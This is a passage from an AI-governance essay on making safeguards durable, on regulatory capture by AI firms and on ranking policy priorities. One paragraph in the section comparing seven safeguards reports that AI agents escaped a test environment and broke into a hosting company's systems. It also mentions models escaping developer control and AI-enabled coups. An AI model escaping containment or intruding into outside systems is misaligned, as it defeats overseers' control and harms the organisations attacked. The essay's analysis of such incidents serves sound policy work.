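Treaties give foreign governments a reason to object when a country drops a safeguard. But they are slow to negotiate, and the least willing country can weaken them. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, lets each country choose how to deal with private companies and doesn't cover national security. Treaties can also be easy to leave. Joining one normally requires the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present, but presidents have repeatedly withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress. Presidents also brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement twice without a Senate vote, and the country left both times.

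EU law is harder to undo because no national parliament can repeal the AI Act by itself. But the member states and the European Parliament can amend it together, and the omnibus that did so took only about eight months from proposal to law.

### Agencies with their own money

A legislature can weaken an agency by cutting its budget, without repealing the law behind it, so some agencies have an income that doesn't depend on an annual vote. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it let the bureau draw money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit. Lenders challenged this in court, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld it.

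The bureau's funding protected it from Congress, but not from the president. In February 2025 its new acting director, a Trump appointee, told staff to stop most of their work and declined the next instalment of money. Congress nearly halved the funding limit a few months later. The bureau still existed, and the laws it was supposed to enforce had hardly changed.

An AI regulator could have a harder time than the bureau did. Banks need some regulation to keep customers' trust, and the bureau was over a decade old when the attack came. A new AI agency would be weakest in its first years, while it was still hiring. Permanent funding also makes it harder for legislators to cut an agency's budget if it performs badly or becomes too friendly with the firms it regulates. Still, even a badly weakened agency can be worth having because legislators can strengthen it later, as Congress did with the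 Interstate Commerce Commission in 1906.

### Rights that people can enforce

If only an attorney general can enforce a law, one official can make it irrelevant by bringing no cases. Letting individuals sue creates millions of possible enforcers, and a government that dislikes the law can't stop them all. Illinois let individuals sue under a 2008 law that requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging software, though no official had sued the company.

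Companies oppose this device for the same reason, so including it makes a bill harder to pass. Colorado's new law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before suing.

Lawsuits can provoke a backlash. In 2023, Illinois's highest court ruled that each scan of a worker's finger could count as a separate violation of the state's biometric privacy law, which exposed employers that scanned workers every day to potentially enormous damages. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award. Companies also use contracts that send disputes to private arbitration, and federal courts turn away plaintiffs who can't show concrete harm. A right to sue therefore works better for protecting a right to human review than for preventing a general loss of influence.

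### Benefits that create defenders

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some US reforms lasted and others were undone after Congress passed them. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes and used the revenue to cut tax rates. Each taxpayer gained a little and had no reason to organise, while the industries that had lost their loopholes kept lobbying. Over the following years, Congress reopened the loopholes one at a time.

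Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and the reform has lasted. It abolished the board that had set fares and routes, so no agency was left to run the old system. Airlines then bought aircraft and built networks for the new market, and passengers got used to cheaper tickets. Going back would have taken away something many people already had. Patashnik argues that a reform survives if it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and gives people reasons to invest in the new one.

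*Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines a related theory by the legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn about how some ordinary laws become almost as hard to remove as constitutional clauses. Social movements win these laws, and the agencies that carry them out help make them an accepted part of public life. A safeguard that a few experts negotiate with a few legislators would lack such a movement.

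Whether a law survives can depend on whether its benefits arrive before its costs. In 1988 Congress gave older Americans better protection against large medical bills and charged them an extra tax to pay for it. Many started owing the tax before they had received much of the new coverage. Congress repealed most of the law in 1989.

For AI, this suggests attaching a visible payment to a token tax from the first year, even a small one. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians still cut it even though doing so angers voters. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in most years since 2016 residents have received less than they would have under the original formula. A dividend also creates defenders who might let a government drop the rest of the law, such as a limit on automated policing, as long as the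 money kept coming.

Businesses can also defend safeguards. If Congress required AI developers to hire licensed auditors, the auditors would lobby to keep the requirement, whether or not their audits found any problems.

### Company charters and trusts

Founders can write limits into a company's structure without a legislature. This is easiest when the company is young and investors have little say, which fits the advice to act early. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit, and when it created a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control and owed investors no duty to make a profit.

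In November 2023 the board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the formal power to dismiss him, but the staff and Microsoft had enough power in practice to reverse the decision.

Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. That lets the company correct mistakes, but it also makes the trust depend on the restraint of the people it is meant to check. A charter also binds only one company, and if its limits are expensive, a rival without them may grow faster.

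### Rules that survive on paper

Opponents can often weaken a safeguard by cutting its budget or leaving posts empty, which takes fewer votes and attracts less attention than repeal. Suppose a law has a 3% yearly risk of repeal, and its enforcement also weakens by 7% a year. After ten years, the expected protection would be 36% of its original level, about the same as for a fully enforced law with a 10% yearly risk of repeal.

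Lack of expertise can weaken a safeguard even when no one is hostile to it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), argues that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check those claims. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and whether these had affected Europe. It has the legal power to demand answers, and eventually to fine companies or remove their models from the market, but it is less clear that it could tell if an answer were wrong.

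A regulator that doubles its technical staff still falls behind if the number of systems it must check grows tenfold. Tying its budget to the industry's revenue, for example through a fee, would help the two grow together. But firms would then have one more reason to oppose the fee, and the regulator would have a stake in the industry's growth.

Sometimes expertise survives a rule's repeal. The federal standards agency continued its work on AI risk after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, and the government's AI safety institute carried on under a new name. Staff who know how to test models are useful to a later government even if the law that first funded them has been repealed.

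### Binding later majorities

Entrenchment lets people who hold power today overrule people who hold it later. If voters in 2035 want to repeal a tax, it is hard to explain why voters in 2027 should be able to stop them. Levinson and Sachs ask when obstacles to political change become "democratically pathological". They point out that public law condemns formal entrenchment but ignores or excuses functional entrenchment that can have the same effect.

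A supporter of the closing-window argument can reply that the majority in 2035 may not be choosing freely. If AI firms control what voters hear and which candidates can afford to run, a vote for repeal reflects the firms' wishes, and entrenchment protects voters from the firms. This reply has some force, but almost anyone who expects to lose a future vote could make it. AI firms could also use the same devices, for example by defending a long federal ban on state AI laws as protection from a future panic.

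The other worry is that entrenchment would lock in errors. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act barely covered general-purpose models, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet. If the EU had put that text into its treaties, it would have needed every member state's agreement to fix it. If Raposo is right that the final act overregulates, entrenching it would have locked in too much regulation. AI changes faster than railways did, so detailed rules about it will probably become outdated faster.

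Sunset clauses guard against mistaken laws by making them expire unless legislators renew them. They also help a law's opponents, who only have to prevent a renewal vote. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it after ten years. If a safeguard needs renewal every five years and has a 60% chance each time, it has a 36% chance of surviving two renewals. If reformers are losing strength, a sunset clause is close to the worst possible design for a safeguard.

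Sunset clauses work better on concessions than on safeguards. Colorado's 60-day grace period for companies ends in 2030, so the law will get stricter if the legislature does nothing. Legislators who have to accept a weak clause to pass a bill could put an end date on that clause alone.

Scheduled review is a milder remedy. The law requires legislators or an expert body to reconsider it every few years, but it stays in force if they can't agree. That makes errors easier to notice without letting a minority end the law by stalling, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix them. Congress renewed a key part of the Voting Rights Act in 2006, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate, but kept a decades-old formula for deciding which places it covered. The Supreme Court struck the formula down in 2013 because it was out of date, and that part of the act stopped working.

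Another answer is to entrench procedures and leave policies easy to change. A constitution could protect fair elections, independent courts and the public's right to know how the government uses AI, while each new majority set its own tax rates and safety standards. Later voters would lose little freedom, since these procedures let them reverse earlier decisions. An ordinary law can make the same division. The AI Act fixes the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk, but lets the Commission adjust the amount of computing that puts a model in that group.

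But procedures can favor some outcomes over others. The Senate's 60-vote rule has helped block safeguards as well as protect existing laws. A rule that every important government decision needs human approval may also sound like a procedure, but if AI became much better than people at some of those decisions, it would be a policy with large downsides that later voters might reasonably want to drop.

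## Early rules written to suit incumbent firms

Reformers who act quickly have little time to learn how AI systems work, so they may rely on AI companies to help write the rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from a new technology risk regulatory capture, where regulation serves the regulated firms instead of the public. If reformers have also made the law hard to repeal, acting early could leave people worse off than waiting.

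### How firms get the rules they want

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treated regulation as something firms buy from politicians. Firms want things only a government can provide, such as subsidies, minimum prices and limits on new competitors. Politicians need votes and money, and a well-organised industry can supply both. One of Stigler's examples was the board that controlled US air routes, which had not let in any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The economist Sam Peltzman pointed out in 1976 that politicians also lose votes when prices get too high, so an industry should usually get only part of what it wants.

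Firms can also get favorable rules without paying for them. Regulators need people who understand the industry, and many of those people used to work in it or hope to. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them. But an official can impress future employers by being tough. A 2015 study by deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left to defend companies had, on average, enforced the law more aggressively than their colleagues.

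A rule that costs every firm the same amount to comply with can help large firms, even if nobody wrote it as a favour to them. Suppose a law requires each AI developer to spend $20 million a year on audits and a compliance team. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million, which is probably more than its profit. The large developer might be willing to pay $20 million if it removed a competitor. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how incumbents that raise their rivals' costs this way can charge more or gain market share.

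The effect is weaker in an industry that is already expensive to enter. If training a competitive model costs $1 billion, another $20 million adds only 2%. The effect also depends on the kind of safeguard. A 10% token tax takes the same share of sales from every firm, apart from the cost of the paperwork.

### Did the railroads want regulation?

In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), Gabriel Kolko used executives' letters and the trade press to argue that the railroads had wanted federal regulation all along. In the 1870s and 1880s, the companies kept forming pools, agreements to share traffic or revenue so that nobody would cut prices, but members kept cheating and prices kept falling. Meanwhile, states were passing their own rules. According to Kolko, the railroads wanted a federal commission to end the price wars and protect them from the states. AI companies that ask Congress to replace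 state laws with a single national one are making a similar request.

Kolko's thesis fits the Elkins Act of 1903 well. The act banned secret discounts to large shippers, and railroads supported it because the discounts were costing them money. The original law of 1887 is a much weaker fit because it banned pools, which many railroad managers had wanted the government to enforce. Edward Purcell (1967) objected that businessmen, including railroad men, had no common position on the bill. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that once the commission had real power, it refused price increases the railroads needed and left them short of money to invest, which a captured commission would hardly have done.

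Alternatively, the executives may have supported regulation in their letters only because they expected some law to pass. A firm in that position has good reason to support the mildest version, even if it would prefer none. For the same reason, an AI company's endorsement of a bill doesn't show that it wanted regulation.

Kolko's description suits the commission's later years better. In 1935 Congress put trucking under the commission's control, and for decades the commission limited the number of new trucking firms, which protected the railroads and established truckers. So even a law that reformers write can come to serve incumbent firms long after the reformers have stopped paying attention.

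### What Europe's privacy law did to smaller firms

Some of the best measurements of how a digital law affects competition come from studies of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for tasks such as advertising and counting visitors. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

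A week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15% fewer vendors. Three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline, so the GDPR probably caused it. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration, which measures how far a few firms dominate, rose by 17% overall and by 25% in advertising. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase. The increase didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so it probably resulted from website owners' choices. They may have thought large vendors were legally safer.

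By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, though advertising was still about 6% more concentrated. The effect may have been temporary. But regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they had stopped worrying about the law. Vendor use had also been growing for years, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting loss. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group, so they put more weight on the first week's results.

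In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The number of new apps that became popular fell almost as much, so people would have used some of the missing apps. Using a model of how developers decide whether to launch an app, they estimated that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

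The finding about disappearing apps is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, though it should have lost many apps too if the GDPR had made a third of apps unviable.

The finding about new apps is stronger, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. Launches had started falling before May 2018, which could be because developers saw the law coming or because the app market was maturing. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said the new requirements and costs had led them not to launch an app they had already built. That supports the view that the law reduced launches, though probably by less than 47%.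 The study measured the number of apps, so it can't show that big developers gained at the expense of small ones.

Large technology companies lobbied against the GDPR, and French regulators later fined Google €250 million over tracking cookies. Yet Google gained market share, at least for a while. A law can therefore help the biggest firms even if they opposed it.

### From licensing to "disastrous"

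In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could withdraw a developer's licence for breaking safety rules. He was testifying at the first of six hearings on AI that the subcommittee held over two years. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which examines industry influence on these hearings, counts 21 witnesses across them.

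Many people in the industry suspected that OpenAI, which then had the best model, wanted a licence to keep competitors out. The investor Marc Andreessen compared the supporters of AI regulation to "Baptists and bootleggers", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle coined for coalitions like the one behind bans on selling alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. In this comparison, people who worry about AI give companies like OpenAI a respectable reason to ask for protection. (Altman did tell the senators that new rules shouldn't hold back small companies and open-source developers.)

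OpenAI's other positions don't fit very well with the suspicion that it wanted licensing as a barrier to competitors. It had also given European officials a white paper arguing for narrow rules on general-purpose models, which *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats as an example of the risk of capture. It later opposed California's SB 1047, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. If OpenAI had wanted the barrier, it gave up on the idea just as competitors were catching up. One could reply that a barrier is useless once competitors have entered the market, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI found it easier to support regulation in general than any particular rule.

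Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

### What policy experts saw

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts, mostly in the United States, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and picked the ones they thought mattered most for AI.

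| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status as experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes deciding which risks officials discuss and what counts as a solution. One expert said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than their critics. Another worried that when companies publish voluntary safety policies, they set the agenda for the laws that follow. California's SB 53, which made such policies compulsory for large developers, may be an example.

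Several experts expected more staff to move between government and industry once AI laws passed, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written the first rules. A top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had already joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of them thought the idea made no sense when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most didn't think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though there was very little policy to capture at the time. These counts reflect what the experts noticed and don't measure how much each channel changed any law. A private promise of a job would be much harder to notice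 than a public campaign.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

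Under Anthropic's draft bill, outside evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares this arrangement unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would require evaluators to be licensed. Under Anthropic's draft, they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

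The draft would also override some state AI laws, so only Congress could make those rules stricter. Hashim thinks the draft could block stronger regulation at a time when such regulation has an unusually good chance of passing. A weak law would then have used up the opportunity described in the closing-window argument. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on companies' security and on AI systems that do AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

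Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a company can shut down its model. He also agreed that the standard for blocking a model shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power, but defended giving the decision to a court.

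The government had blacklisted Anthropic and restricted exports of its models earlier that year, so the company had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. The public might want one too, since officials who can shut down any AI company at will have great power over it. But the draft would have the court consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it doesn't require the court to consider how leaving the model available might harm people. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the company might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A judge could issue a temporary order without first hearing from the company, but officials would still need to know that something was wrong.

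This resembles what most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared, which was that a company that knows the subject well would offer busy legislators a finished text that would require less of the company. It differs from what Stigler described because the draft wouldn't keep new competitors out.

### Proving capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They want anyone alleging it to say what the public interest would require, show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and plausibly caused some of it.

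None of these cases is a clear example of early rules written to suit incumbent firms. The GDPR increased the market share of Google and Facebook, but neither company had pushed for the law. Altman asked for licensing, but Congress never created it. Anthropic wrote a bill that no legislature has enacted. The weakening of SB 1047 comes closer, since Anthropic asked for many of the changes and got them. But it would count only if the original bill was better for the public, which its opponents deny.

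Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where firms have reduced the benefits of a law that is still worth having. If SB 53 is captured, the capture is weak, because repealing the law would leave California without incident reports. The sensible response would be to strengthen it.

Many large firms also oppose rules that supposedly favour them. Google, Meta and OpenAI could have afforded to comply with SB 1047 more easily than most developers, yet all three opposed it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. It puts more emphasis on the risk that lawyers, doctors, universities and other groups threatened by AI might use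 a regulator to protect their incomes.

Safeguards for human influence could also serve incumbents. A rule that a person must approve important decisions might protect citizens from automated government as well as lawyers' fees from competition. Its supporters would have mixed motives, as the railroads' opponents did, but the rule could still be a good one.

Companies can also block a law by calling it regulatory capture. An investor in small AI firms may sincerely fear that a safety law will help the large ones, but defeating the law would save the investor money either way. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they benefit the company making them. If every law that a large firm can afford to obey counts as capture, reformers can't pass anything.

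### Reducing the risk

A size threshold deals with fixed costs most directly. According to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, SB 53 puts its reporting duties on the biggest AI companies. In the earlier example, exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue would spare the small developer completely, and a developer just above the threshold would spend 4% of its revenue on the $20 million cost. But a small company can build a dangerous model. It might also limit its growth to stay under the threshold, though that seems unlikely in an industry growing this fast.

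The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits with the government of Gujarat, in India, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the government assigned the auditors instead, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Measuring smoke is easier than judging an AI model, so rechecking might work less well for AI. But AI auditors have the same reasons to please a paying client, and neither a licence nor a ban on payment by result removes their wish for repeat business.

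Governments also need experts who don't depend on the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend that technical expertise be built in government and civil society, and that AI research be funded independently. Many US states pay an office to represent households when electricity companies ask for higher prices, and a similar office could argue for the public when an agency writes AI rules. Waiting periods before officials can join the companies they regulated would also help, but if they are too long, good engineers may refuse government jobs.

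A legislature could require lobbyists to publish any bill text they propose, which would cost almost nothing. Only a few congressional offices had seen Anthropic's draft in the weeks before it leaked, and the company agreed to change it within days of the leak. Lobbyists would probably respond to such a rule by making more suggestions in conversation, but a long bill is hard to dictate that way.

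It is less clear how much freedom to give the regulator. A regulator that can't change the rules can't fix a weak early law, but letting it change them gives companies another chance to influence the rules after voters have stopped paying attention. One compromise is for the law to set minimum duties that the regulator can raise but not lower.

### When waiting would make capture worse

Delay helps if outsiders are learning faster than the industry is gaining influence. A legislator who knew nothing about AI testing in 2023 could learn from California's incident reports in 2027 and write a better law. Delay also helps if the companies wrote the only available draft and independent experts need another year to write their own.

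Waiting to write rules does harm if companies keep the important evidence to themselves, because their advantage then grows over time. It also does harm if the industry is consolidating. When several developers disagree, legislators can check one company's advice against another's, and the others will complain about a rule that favours one of them. If two or three remain and they agree, nobody with comparable knowledge is left to object. The worst time to start would be after agencies had come to rely on the same companies' AI to draft and check their rules.

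## Which safeguards to put first

Nobody can campaign for every safeguard at once, so even reformers who fully accept the closing-window argument have to choose which to pursue first. Some safeguards would probably be about as easy to pass in 2032 as in 2027, and reformers would lose little by leaving those until later.

### A ranking rule

One way to compare safeguards is to score each of them by

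benefit × chance of enactment × chance of survival

Benefit is how much more influence people would have with the safeguard than without it. Survival means the safeguard still works after a chosen period, such as ten years.

Suppose reformers could write the same protection either as an ordinary law or in a form that is harder to repeal. The ordinary law has a 30% chance of passing and, with a 10% risk of repeal each year, a 35% chance of then surviving ten years. Its chance of both passing and lasting is therefore 10.5%. The harder-to-repeal version has only a 15% chance of passing, but its yearly repeal risk is 3%, which gives it a 74% chance of surviving and an overall chance of 11.1%. The two options are practically tied, since nobody can estimate such odds to within a few percentage points.

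The two options are otherwise tied, so timing decides which to try first. Suppose the odds of passing the harder-to-repeal version will halve within three years, while the ordinary law's odds stay the same. If reformers try the harder-to-repeal version now, and fall back on the ordinary law in three years if they fail, they have a 20% chance of winning a law that lasts ten years. If they try them in the opposite order, they have a 14% chance.

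Sometimes reformers should try the safeguard with the lower score first. If the harder-to-repeal version had only an 8% chance of passing today, it would score 5.9%, well below the ordinary law. Trying it first would still be better, by 16% to 13%, because the ordinary law loses nothing by waiting. Reformers who will get only one attempt should pick the highest score, but those who expect several should start with whichever safeguard loses most from delay.

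A safeguard's benefit can also shrink over time. A law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies does less good as those companies replace staff with AI, even if the law stays just as easy to pass.

### Ord's timing argument

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, is about when people should do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. Ord argues that we see the future less clearly the further ahead we look, which is a reason to leave work on specific dangers until later. Someone who spends a decade on one danger may find that it was the wrong one, or that other people would have dealt with it anyway.

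Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord's examples include correcting a movement's direction, gaining lasting skills or influence, and recruiting people who will recruit others. Projects with many steps that must happen in sequence also need an early start. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done too soon has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable.

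Detailed technical rules suffer most when lawmakers fail to foresee how AI will develop. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that the $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have been more or less obsolete within months, because the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its best system. A law requiring lobbyists to disclose their clients doesn't depend on predicting what AI will cost.

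Ord counts political influence among the flexible resources worth building early, because people can later use it for whatever turns out to matter. But this assumes influence lasts without much upkeep. If people's influence fell by 20% a year, only about a third of it would remain after five years, and they would do better to use it to secure something more durable.

Ord was also writing when the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, which seemed to leave 25 years or more. Twelve of those years have passed, and some prominent forecasters now expect such systems much sooner than 2040. By Ord's reasoning, the balance should have moved towards direct work, such as passing laws.

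### Preserving leverage or using it

Some safeguards, such as lobbying disclosure, mainly preserve people's influence so they can win later disputes, while others, such as a token tax, mainly use the influence people have now to get an immediate result.

Suppose a disclosure law is certain to pass and is worth 1 by itself, while a tax worth 10 has a 20% chance of passing. Disclosure would raise that chance to 30% by showing voters who is paying to stop the tax. Starting with disclosure is then worth 4 on average (1 + 0.3 × 10), and starting with the tax is worth 3 (0.2 × 10 + 1). But if the tax's chance halves to 15% while reformers work on disclosure, starting with disclosure is worth only 2.5 (1 + 0.15 × 10), and the tax should go first. The case for starting with disclosure gets weaker the faster the tax's chance falls.

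*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* gives a condition for how much leverage people need over AI systems themselves. In its model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them as well off as they were before AI only if

(1 − θ) + γ > x

where θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could produce without people, γ is the fraction people could destroy if bargaining failed, and x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before. If the AI would lose 20% of its output without people, people could destroy another 10%, and they need 25% of resources, the condition holds. If the AI's dependence on people drops to 10%, it fails.

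In the same model, it matters who has the leverage. If many groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other and none gains much. If one small group controls it, that group can stay well off until the AI hardly needs anyone, while everybody else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. Government control of advanced chips could therefore preserve human leverage over AI, but most people would keep their influence only if they also controlled the government.

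### Seven safeguards compared

These ratings are rough judgements for the United States in late 2026.

| Safeguard | Chance of passing soon | Durability | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | Fairly good | Medium | Rises as AI replaces staff |
| Public technical expertise | Fairly good | Medium | High, because it takes years to build |
| Lobbying disclosure | Medium | Medium | Medium |
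| Limits on campaign spending | Very low | High, if in the Constitution | Uncertain |
| Taxes on AI revenue | Low | Medium, if voters see a benefit | High if firms use more of their wealth |
| Public ownership stakes | Low | Depends on who holds the shares | High if share prices keep rising |
| Human control of police and military force | Low for laws, better for contracts | High for laws, low for contracts | Very high once machines can replace soldiers |

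Reporting duties place little burden on companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that the federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea.

The case for such duties grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. LawAI (2026), the research institute where Winter and Bullock work, called for mandatory incident reports and powers to investigate to be in place before the next major incident.

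Congress could fill a gap in whistleblower protection with a short bill. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect people who tell the right agency about a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. Neither measure gives voters direct power over AI companies, so most of the benefit depends on someone using the information.

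Public expertise takes longer to build, because an agency can't gain five years of experience in one year, however much it spends. The UK's institute for testing AI has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even the UK's funding is far too low. They suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Government experts also serve whoever directs them. One reader of Bullock's (2026) summary of the essay in the newsletter AI Frontiers replied that the Supreme Court had just let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, which would make it hard to build an expert staff there. Putting some of the experts in Congress and state governments would reduce the damage one president could do.

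Limits on campaign spending would address the firms' political power more directly than disclosure would. But since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that limits on independent campaign spending violate free speech, so capping what super PACs spend would take a constitutional amendment or a Court that rules differently. Disclosure needs only an ordinary law, so it makes sense to start with that.

A token tax isn't quite ready either. Irwin and colleagues explain that nobody can yet verify a company's token counts reliably without inside access to its models. A firm that ran an open model on its own chips could avoid the tax altogether. A tax on AI companies' revenue would be cruder but easier to check, and Casar's bill allows both.

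Irwin and colleagues also mention AI sovereign wealth funds, through which the public could own part of the industry. If AI companies keep growing, the shares will cost more later. A later government could sell the fund's shares, as Britain did with many of its state companies in the 1980s. Giving shares directly to citizens would make them harder for a government to take back. But when Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a few people ended up owning much of the country's industry.

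Human control of force is probably the most beneficial of the seven safeguards, because soldiers' ability to refuse orders may be the last check people lose. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) proposes that no single person should command enough military AI systems to seize power, that armed forces should use systems from several developers, and that AI should refuse to break the law. Forethought observes that laws are harder to adopt than company policies, but also harder to remove.

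Contracts between governments and AI companies are a possible middle course. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself, though it can punish the supplier, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Forethought thinks that even removable safeguards would prevent some coups, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

A law might also fail without anyone repealing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink so subtly that people give up their authority before anyone notices. It calls for a clear definition of this loss and ways to detect it. Until researchers have those, an officer could satisfy a requirement for "human control" by approving whatever the software recommends.

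On these ratings, reporting duties and public expertise should come early because they are achievable and would help with almost everything else. Control of force should also come early, despite its poor odds, because a law passed too late might be useless. Whether a tax comes next depends mostly on how fast its odds are falling.

### Binding laws or the ability to make them

Irwin and colleagues want binding measures in place before governments lose the motive to pass them. On this view, a flawed law is better than a well-designed one that comes after its opponents have become too strong. Legislators can also strengthen a weak law later, as Congress did with railroad regulation, though firms may have written the early version to suit themselves.

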